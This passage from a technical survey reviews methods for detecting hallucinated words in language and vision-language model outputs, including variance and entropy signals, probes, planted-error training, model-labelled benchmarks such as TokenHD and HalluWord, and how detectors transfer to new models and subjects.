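CORTEX also came first with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The gain on RAGTruth is more convincing because people marked its hallucinated spans. In HalluRAG, GPT-4o labelled whole sentences, and the researchers counted every token in a flagged sentence as hallucinated.

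Only part of the gain comes from comparing the two inputs. On RAGTruth, Δh alone had an average precision of 0.47, about the same as RAGLens. Adding the residual raised this to 0.53, and smoothing raised it to 0.59. Smoothing may help with the later tokens of a span, since it spreads a high score to neighbouring words. When the task was only to detect whether an answer contained any hallucination, CORTEX did not consistently outperform the other methods.

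For CORTEX, Furumai and colleagues fed finished answers to a separate open-weight model and used that model's internal states. The method therefore works on answers from commercial models whose internals are secret, but it shows how the second model processes a false word, not what happened inside the first model when it wrote the word. It also needs documents to compare the answers against and training data with labelled spans.

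### Variation between repeated answers

If a model invents a name, it might invent a different one next time. Several detectors therefore have the model answer the same prompt repeatedly and look for disagreement. Kumar (2025), in *Detecting Token-Level Hallucinations Using Variance Signals*, applies this idea to single tokens. The model writes three answers at a temperature of 0.9. For each position t, the method takes the log probability of the token in each answer and computes the variance:

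Var_t = (1/n) Σ_i (log p_t⁽ⁱ⁾ − μ_t)²

Here n is the number of answers and μ_t is the mean log probability at that position. If the variance is above 0.5, the token counts as hallucinated.

On 100 unanswerable questions, the method flagged 72% of the tokens from GPT-Neo 125M, 65% from Falcon 1B and 27% from Mistral 7B. Kumar calls these percentages hallucination rates but did not compare the flagged tokens with human labels. The results show that the largest model's probabilities varied less, but they do not establish that it hallucinated less. Kumar also reports a rate of about 60% for Mistral with only one answer per question, which the formula cannot produce because the variance of a single number is zero.

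A more basic problem is that the formula can flag true answers and miss false ones. Suppose the tokens at one position have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The variance is 1.07, so the method flags them, even if all three answers are true and one just uses an unusual word. If the model writes "Paris" with a probability of 0.9 in all three answers, the variance is zero, whether or not Mike was in Paris. Answers of different lengths cause further errors, because the fifth token of one answer may not correspond to the fifth token of another. Kumar acknowledges that the method does poorly on short or deterministic answers.

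Semantic entropy avoids false alarms over wording by grouping the repeated answers by meaning. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, give the formula as

SE ≈ −(1/C) Σ_i log p(c_i | x)

Here C is the number of groups and p(c_i | x) is the probability of group i for prompt x. If every answer means "Leeds", there is one group with a probability of 1, and the result is zero even if their wording differs. Two equally likely groups give 0.69. But the result applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which word is wrong, and it is also zero if every answer means "Paris".

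### Lyapunov probes

The previous methods measure how much the output varies by chance. In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) propose detecting sensitivity to small changes instead. They divide a model's internal states into three regions. In the first, the model knows the answer and small changes don't matter. In the second, it reliably declines to answer. The third is an unstable boundary between the other two, where small changes can alter the answer, and they expect most hallucinations to occur there.

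A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. This one receives hidden states from three layers, h, and the size of a perturbation, δ, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed states. It outputs a confidence V(h, δ) between 0 and 1 that the model can answer correctly. The disturbances include replaced words, inserted tokens and random noise in the hidden states. Training minimises

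L = L_BCE + λ · E[max(0, ∂V/∂δ)]

L_BCE is the usual penalty for wrong classifications of undisturbed questions. The other term penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The probe is named after Lyapunov's theory of stability but does not calculate Lyapunov exponents.

For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision, rose from 0.79 with an ordinary probe to 0.86. The gains were small on many other tests, and for Qwen3-4B the ordinary probe was slightly better on questions about obscure people and things. Training on disturbed inputs made a clear difference for only one of four models, Llama 3 8B. Without these inputs, the score was 0.7 points out of 100 lower for Llama 2 7B and slightly higher for the other two models, although Luan and colleagues describe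 the loss as 2 to 4 points.

As evidence for their theory, they show that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows. But the training penalty forces this decline, and the probe receives the size of the disturbance as an input. The curve therefore shows that the training worked, not that the language model is less stable when it hallucinates. Testing that would require disturbing the questions and comparing how often true and false answers change. The theory also has no region for false answers that stay the same under small changes.

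### Confident and repeated errors

Models commonly make errors with high certainty even though they know the right answer. To find such errors, Simhi and colleagues took trivia and search questions that a model consistently answered correctly when asked directly. They then put each question into a slightly different, natural-sounding prompt and collected the wrong answers. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from wrong ones.

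Between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers were above the threshold, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. For the Mistral 7B base model, 11% of errors on trivia questions counted as certain by semantic entropy, and 18% by token probability. On search questions, the figures were 20% and 40%. A detector using any of these measures with that threshold would miss these errors.

These errors also show that a model can be certain of an answer that changes with the prompt. Each wrong answer was sensitive to the prompt by design, because the model had answered the direct question correctly. Yet the model could give the wrong answer a high probability under the new prompt. The new wording had moved the logits far enough to meet the flip condition and put the wrong token well ahead. A wide margin therefore does not prove that the model would have produced the same word under a slightly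 different prompt.

Other errors persist however the question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and decoding settings. They call a confident error a semantic illusion if at least one version produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt in at least one version, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

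Even semantic illusions are fairly persistent. In the median case, only 17% of paraphrases produced the right answer with a Gemma model and 13% with a Llama model. Confabulations, however, can change from one answer to the next. A model may name a different wrong person each time, and repeating the question would then reveal the error. The label also depends on which paraphrases are tried, because one more might have produced the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that the labels settle after about ten paraphrases.

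They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors flagged expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but maybe", more often than confident false answers. Signals from inside the model were more informative about confabulations than signals from its output. This is a good reason to keep studying hidden states, but the results apply to whole answers and do not show which word is false.

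One probable cause of stable errors is that the model has learned something false. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) argues that such errors usually come with low uncertainty, and recommends combining uncertainty measures with retrieved documents or corrections to the model's knowledge. The repeated wrong answers that Tan and colleagues collected fit this explanation. For example, if a model has wrongly learned that Mike was in Paris, repeating the question will not reveal the mistake, but a document that places him in Leeds might.

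Instability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for hallucination. It can still help find words the model has guessed, as the results on first tokens suggest.

### Word position in image captions

A signal can also predict hallucinations without measuring either support or uncertainty. Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton demonstrated this in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). Six models that describe images each captioned 5,000 photographs, and a program checked the objects they mentioned against a list for each photograph. The researchers' baseline used only an object's position in the caption, counted in tokens. Models tend to mention large, obvious objects first, and hallucinated objects tend to come later.

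The table shows each signal's average AUROC over the six models. The last column comes from an experiment on one of them, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Chen and colleagues removed the sentences before an object, which moved the object earlier in the caption, and recalculated its score. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept the object's position about the same. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the fall in the score was due to position.

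| Signal | What it measures | AUROC | Share of the fall due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Spread of the model's probabilities | 0.719 | – |
| Internal Confidence | How well parts of the image predict the word | 0.762 | – |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity between the word and parts of the image | 0.732 | 20% |
| GLSim | Similarity to parts of the image and to the end of the prompt | 0.795 | 67% |
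| SVAR | Attention to the image | 0.813 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words in the caption | 0.812 | 98% |
| Word position | Number of tokens before the word | 0.797 | – |

Counting tokens worked about as well as the best internal signals and better than several others. The two attention signals had the highest averages, but in LLaVA they depended almost entirely on position. They also worked nearly as well when the researchers kept the caption and replaced the photograph with a blank grey image. A signal that measured whether the photograph supports a word should have failed with the blank image, as entropy and Internal Confidence did.

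Position is useful only when models describe prominent objects first. When the researchers asked LLaVA to begin with the smallest or least obvious things, hallucinated objects appeared much earlier. The two attention signals then did little better than guessing.

These results cover object names in captions and do not show that position explains the results on text. They do suggest that other studies could add a simple check by comparing their detectors with one based only on a word's position in the answer. None of the five detectors that Furumai and colleagues compared with CORTEX was based on position, so it is unclear how well position would have predicted hallucinated words in their tests.

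The signals also contain different information. For LLaVA, position alone had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.51. Adding the two attention signals raised it only to 0.53. Adding the two similarity signals then raised it to 0.61, and adding Internal Confidence raised it to 0.66. Entropy and token probability were among the weakest detectors on their own, but adding them raised the area further, to 0.71.

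## Detectors that read the finished text word by word

A detector that needs only the source and the finished output can check text from any model, including commercial models whose internal signals are secret. But it has to learn from examples with marked hallucinations, and people mark words slowly and often disagree. To get labels with less human work, some researchers plant errors in correct text, so they know where the errors are. Others have stronger language models mark the hallucinations.

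### Learning from planted errors

Zhou and colleagues pioneered planted errors for this task in 2020. They took correct translations and summaries, removed random words and had BART, a model that restores damaged text, fill the gaps. BART could not see the source, so it had to guess. A program then compared the result with the original and marked every word that differed. Here is an invented example:

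| Correct translation | Mike | left | Leeds | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With gaps | Mike | … | … | on | Monday |
| Refilled | Mike | departed | Paris | on | Monday |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The labels take almost no effort to produce, but some are wrong. "Paris" is correctly labeled a hallucination, but "departed" gets the same label even though it only paraphrases "left".

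The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained language model to predict the labels from the source, the refilled text and the correct text with some words hidden at random. If they hadn't hidden any words, the model could have learned to look for differences between the refilled and correct texts instead of checking the source. In use, the model receives only the source and the output.

Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on output from two translation models and four summarisers, in which people had marked the hallucinated words. They compared it with simple programs that flag any word without a match in the source. The last column gives the F1 score for flagging every word, which can be calculated from the share of hallucinated words.

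| Text | Hallucinated | Detector, F1 | Best word matching, F1 | Flagging every word, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations, Transformer | 18% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Translations, mBART | 11% | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Summaries, PtGen | 46% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Summaries, TConvS2S | 53% | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Summaries, TranS2S | 47% | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Summaries, BERTS2S | 38% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

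The detector clearly works on translations. On summaries, it scores about the same as flagging every word, possibly in part because it could not process long articles in full.

The detector was also better at estimating how much of a text is hallucinated than at identifying which words are. In the Transformer's translations, it flagged 18.6% of the tokens, almost exactly the share that people had marked, but about a third of the tokens it flagged were the wrong ones.

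BART fills each gap using the words on both sides, as BERT does in the HaDes corpus, so its errors may differ from those a model makes while generating text. BART is also not given the source, so its errors can't include misreadings of it.

For their Sinhala-to-English detector (October 2026), Obeysekara and Jayatilleke rewrote English sentences at a high sampling temperature, swapped names, distorted numbers, replaced words with antonyms and exchanged subjects and objects. The detector reached an F1 of 0.84 on a test set made in the same way.

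To check whether the detector used the source, the researchers paired correct translations with the wrong Sinhala sentences. The detector flagged all of them, compared with 4.5% when they were paired with the right source. But another detector, which saw no Sinhala in training or testing, still reached an F1 of 0.62. The planted errors evidently leave traces in the English alone, such as an antonym that does not fit its sentence, though a fluent hallucination may leave none.

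They also ran the detector on eight systems' translations of 1,485 sentences, without human labels to check the results. It flagged between 51 and 433 translations per system. At a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, it would flag about 67 per system even if every translation were correct. The 51 and 70 flags for the two versions of NLLB-200, which had the fewest, could therefore all be false alarms.

Researchers now often have a language model insert the errors. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), which covers answers based on code, tool output and documents, prompts the model to keep each replacement as small as possible and to change less than 30% of the answer. This should produce more natural errors than random gaps do, although the model still edits a finished answer instead of making a mistake while writing.

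*HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, offers some evidence that training on planted errors helps detectors find real ones. A detector trained only on planted errors found all 20 real hallucinations that annotators had identified in 1,161 reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector wrongly flagged about 250 of them, and only about one in 14 of its flags was correct.

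### Labels from stronger models

TokenHD, the system described in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (May 2026), learns from errors that a model made by itself. It looks for mistakes in solutions to mathematical problems. Its developers produced the training labels in five steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each problem.
2. Four critic models (GPT-4.1, o4-mini, QwQ-32B and a small DeepSeek model) read each solution repeatedly and quoted the fragments they considered wrong.
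3. A program looked for each quotation in the solution. Only 64% matched exactly, often because a critic had changed the format of a formula. o4-mini then corrected the quotations in up to three rounds, which raised the share to 98%.
4. Every token that overlapped a quoted fragment got a 1 and every other token a 0. The average over a critic's repeated readings gave each token a score between 0 and 1.
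5. A weighted average combined the critics' scores.

If a_i⁽ᵏ⁾ is the score that critic k gives token i, the training label is

a_i = Σ_k w_k a_i⁽ᵏ⁾, with Σ_k w_k = 1

The developers chose the weights w_k that brought these labels closest to reference labels on a small set of solutions. o4-mini received a weight of about 0.60, GPT-4.1 about 0.30 and QwQ-32B about 0.09. If o4-mini marks a token in every reading, GPT-4.1 marks it in half and the others never do, the token's label is about 0.75. Measured against the reference labels, the weighted labels had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for a plain average.

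The developers discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer but no marked fragment. This makes the labels cleaner but removes the mistakes that the critics found hardest to detect.

They used the remaining 49,000 or so solutions to train versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Because most tokens are sound, the training gives more weight to hallucinated ones. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are hallucinated, each counts 19 times as much as a sound token.

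The table shows results on Math-500, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels, so F1 measures agreement with those two models.

| Detector | F1 on solutions with errors | Tokens wrongly flagged in error-free solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 0.099 | 1.1% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 0.636 | 5.2% |
| TokenHD-8B | 0.646 | 1.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.551 | 0.2% |
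| o4-mini | 0.714 | 0.1% |

The smallest detector is better at locating errors than QwQ-32B, which is about 50 times larger, and it gives its scores without first writing out an analysis. But in a correct solution of 500 tokens, it would falsely flag about 26, compared with about one for QwQ-32B. The 8-billion-parameter version is hardly better than the smallest at finding errors in these problems, but it raises only a quarter as many false alarms.

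Marking errors in GPT-4o-mini's failed solutions helped it only slightly when it tried again. With up to three attempts, it corrected 16.9% of these solutions when the prompt stated only that they were wrong, 19.9% when TokenHD had marked the suspicious parts, and 20.3% with the reference marks.

### Evidence from neighbouring words

Hallucinated words come in runs. In the human-labelled corpus RAGTruth, 90% of hallucinated words are immediately followed by another, compared with only 0.6% of non-hallucinated words that are immediately followed by a hallucinated one. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) uses this pattern to combine weak signals that don't require access to the model that wrote the text.

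The method describes each word with 33 numbers, which fall into three groups:

- **Text:** 20 numbers record such things as whether the word occurs in the source, how many recent words did not, and where the word stands in the answer.
- **Entailment:** 7 numbers come from a model that estimates whether the source implies or contradicts the sentence.
- **Language model:** 6 numbers describe how surprising the word is to TinyLlama, a small model that did not write the text.

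A small recurrent network then reads these numbers in both directions along the answer, so a strong signal on one word can raise the scores of its neighbours. This helps with the later words of a hallucinated span, which entropy alone barely detects.

| Detector on RAGTruth | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best single number (a drop in entailment) | 0.641 |
| All 33 numbers, each word judged alone by a linear model | 0.730 |
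| Recurrent network, words in shuffled order | 0.791 |
| Recurrent network, words in their real order | 0.840 |

Word order clearly matters, but the case for combining the three kinds of signal is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In a single training run, the network scored 0.832 with the text group alone and 0.845 with all three. Part of the score could also come from a word's position, which is one of the text features, because hallucinations may be more common in some parts of an answer, as they are in image captions.

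The detector is much better at ranking words by how likely they are to be hallucinated than at labeling them as hallucinated or not. Its F1 is 0.26 for tokens and 0.39 for whole spans. LettuceDetect, which has about 3,000 times as many parameters, reaches 0.59 for spans. By Itkin's count, 5.6% of the words in RAGTruth are hallucinated, and this low rate reduces F1 but not AUROC. The method is better suited to choosing passages for a person to check than to deleting words automatically.

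### HalluWord and its comparison of methods

*HalluWord*, a dataset published in November by Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), provides the broadest comparison of word-level methods. Six models, with three to slightly more than seven billion parameters, each answered 15,341 questions about images. The researchers removed 177 answers whose errors they could not assign to individual words and left the rest unedited, which gave them 91,869 answers with about 829,000 labelled words.

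GPT-6.1-sol and Claude 5.0 Opus labelled every answer independently. The researchers gave both models the image, the question and a reference answer, and instructed them to mark the fewest words that contain each error. The models marked exactly the same words in 83.3% of the answers. In another 8.2% their marks partly overlapped, so the researchers kept the words both had marked and had people review the rest. People also reviewed the remaining 8.4%, where the models' marks did not overlap.

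The 83.3% figure is inflated by answers in which both models found nothing wrong. About 57% of all answers have no hallucinated word in the final labels. If the models agreed on all of these, they marked identical words in only about 61% of the answers that contain an error.

The test set contains all six models' answers to 1,500 questions, half of them about AI-generated images. In this set, 57% of the answers and 8.5% of the words are hallucinated. The table shows average F1 over five of the models and F1 on Qwen3.5-4B, whose labels the researchers kept out of training.

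| Method | Five models | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.247 | 0.215 |
| Improbability of each token | 0.258 | 0.228 |
| Linear probe | 0.560 | – |
| Recurrent probe | 0.578 | – |
| Lyapunov probe | 0.578 | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 0.576 | 0.524 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash, prompted | 0.694 | 0.639 |
| GPT-6.1-sol, prompted | 0.705 | 0.658 |
| OmniDetect, trained | 0.701 | 0.645 |

The uncertainty scores are not much better than flagging every word, which would score about 0.17 on the five models. The comparison puts them at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers chose one threshold on the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and used it for all the models. But their AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is only about 0.7, compared with about 0.92 for most of the probes.

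The Lyapunov probe adds a version of Luan and colleagues' stability penalty to the recurrent probe. The penalty did not change the average F1 and raised AUROC only from 0.922 to 0.924. The recurrent probe is barely better than the linear one, although reading neighbouring words greatly improved Itkin's results. A likely reason is that hidden states already contain information about the surrounding words. The labels also mark single words where possible, which leaves few long runs of marked words for the recurrent probe to use.

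OmniDetect is the researchers' own detector, a version of Qwen3.8-27B with a small number of trainable parameters. Training it on the word labels first raised its F1 from 0.576 to 0.681. Then a copy of the detector with access to the correct answer scored each word, and training OmniDetect to reproduce those scores without access to the answer raised F1 to 0.701. Supplying the correct answer during testing raised F1 to 0.742, so not knowing the answer explains only a small part of the remaining errors.

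Every method was best at finding wrong numbers and misread text in images. OmniDetect scored about 0.80 on questions about numbers and text, but about 0.60 on questions about size and shape.

### Transfer to new models and subjects

OmniDetect scores 5.6 points out of 100 lower on the answers of Qwen3.5-4B than on those of the other five models. GPT-6.1-sol, which was not trained on any of the six, also scores 4.7 points lower on Qwen3.5-4B's answers. Most of OmniDetect's loss is therefore probably because those answers are harder to judge. A detector that reads finished text seems to work well on a new model's answers when the type of question stays the same. In Itkin's results, the average AUROC also fell only slightly, from 0.840 to 0.808, when the network was trained on five of the models in RAGTruth and tested on the sixth.

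Probes are harder to transfer because each model represents words differently. Shi, Fu and colleagues trained a probe on LLaVA and ran the other models' answers through LLaVA. They then fitted a linear map from each model's hidden states to LLaVA's, without needing hallucination labels for the other models.

The map preserved the probe's ranking of words much better than its decisions about which words were hallucinated. On GLM-4.6V-Flash, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.90, nearly the same as the 0.91 of a recurrent probe trained on that model, but its F1 was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for the recurrent probe. The threshold came from LLaVA, which hallucinates about 16% of its words on the test questions, whereas GLM hallucinates about 6%. A developer who reuses a detector on another model may need only a small labelled sample to set a new threshold.

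The same kind of transfer worked far better on planted errors. On HalLoc-Instruct, a dataset of answers with planted hallucinations, the average F1 over all 30 pairs of models was 0.85. On HalluWord, each model's probe averaged between 0.49 and 0.54 on the other five models. The datasets differ in other ways, and on HalLoc-Instruct every model read the same answers, but the gap is another reason to distrust high scores on planted errors.

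A change of subject can lower a detector's scores more. TokenHD was trained only on mathematics and still scored about 0.65 on science and finance questions. But on code, the F1 of its largest version fell to 0.49 on one benchmark and 0.41 on another. Adding code to the training data raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.70.

More data did not always help. TokenHD scored only 0.41 on mathematical solutions by Gemini-2.0-Flash, and adding such solutions to the training data raised the score only to 0.42. Unfamiliar style is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low score. Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

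*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for checking answers about images, trained on both planted and natural errors. Its F1 score on the benchmark MHALO was 0.64, ahead of Gemini-3-Flash at 0.59. On HalluWord it scored only 0.42, well below several general-purpose models without special training. The two benchmarks calculate F1 differently, and MHALO shares some source datasets with the detector's training data, although the researchers removed duplicates.

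F1 can look respectable despite such a failure, as it did when Itkin's network was trained on RAGTruth and tested on PsiloQA, where 53% of the tokens are hallucinated. The network's F1 was 0.71, but flagging every token would give 0.69, and its AUROC was only 0.63.

None of these studies tested a detector on answers from a frontier model of late 2026. TokenHD used answers from models released in 2024, and HalluWord used answers from small models. Stronger models probably make fewer and subtler errors, which would make it harder to detect errors and to choose a threshold.

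### Models as judges of models

When language models supply the reference labels, a detector's score measures how closely its output matches those labels. Flagging a real error that is missing from the labels counts as a false alarm, and flagging a correct step that is labeled as wrong counts as a correct detection.

TokenHD's training labels and test labels come from different models, to keep the detector from simply copying its judges. The separation is incomplete, because the developers chose the critics' weights by comparing the critics with reference labels. They also had people rate a sample of the reference labels, and those for mathematics and science averaged 4.63 out of 5. This is reassuring, but the raters had help from another language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and they judged existing labels instead of making their own.

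In HalluWord, GPT-6.1-sol both supplied labels and achieved the highest average score. Its double role gave it an advantage only if it made similar mistakes when labelling and detecting, and it could not see the reference answers when detecting. Gemini-3.8-Flash, which did no labelling, scored only about one point out of 100 lower, so the double role probably did not cause the large gap between prompted models and probes. It does make the order of the top three methods uncertain, especially since OmniDetect was trained directly on labels from the same source.

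Gemini's score cannot reveal errors that all of these models miss. People reviewed the answers on which the two labellers disagreed, and an extra check covered 300 answers in which both had marked some of the same words. Neither check covered answers that both labellers had judged error-free. A random sample of those answers, labelled by people who have not seen the models' marks, would show how many hallucinated words the benchmark counts as correct.
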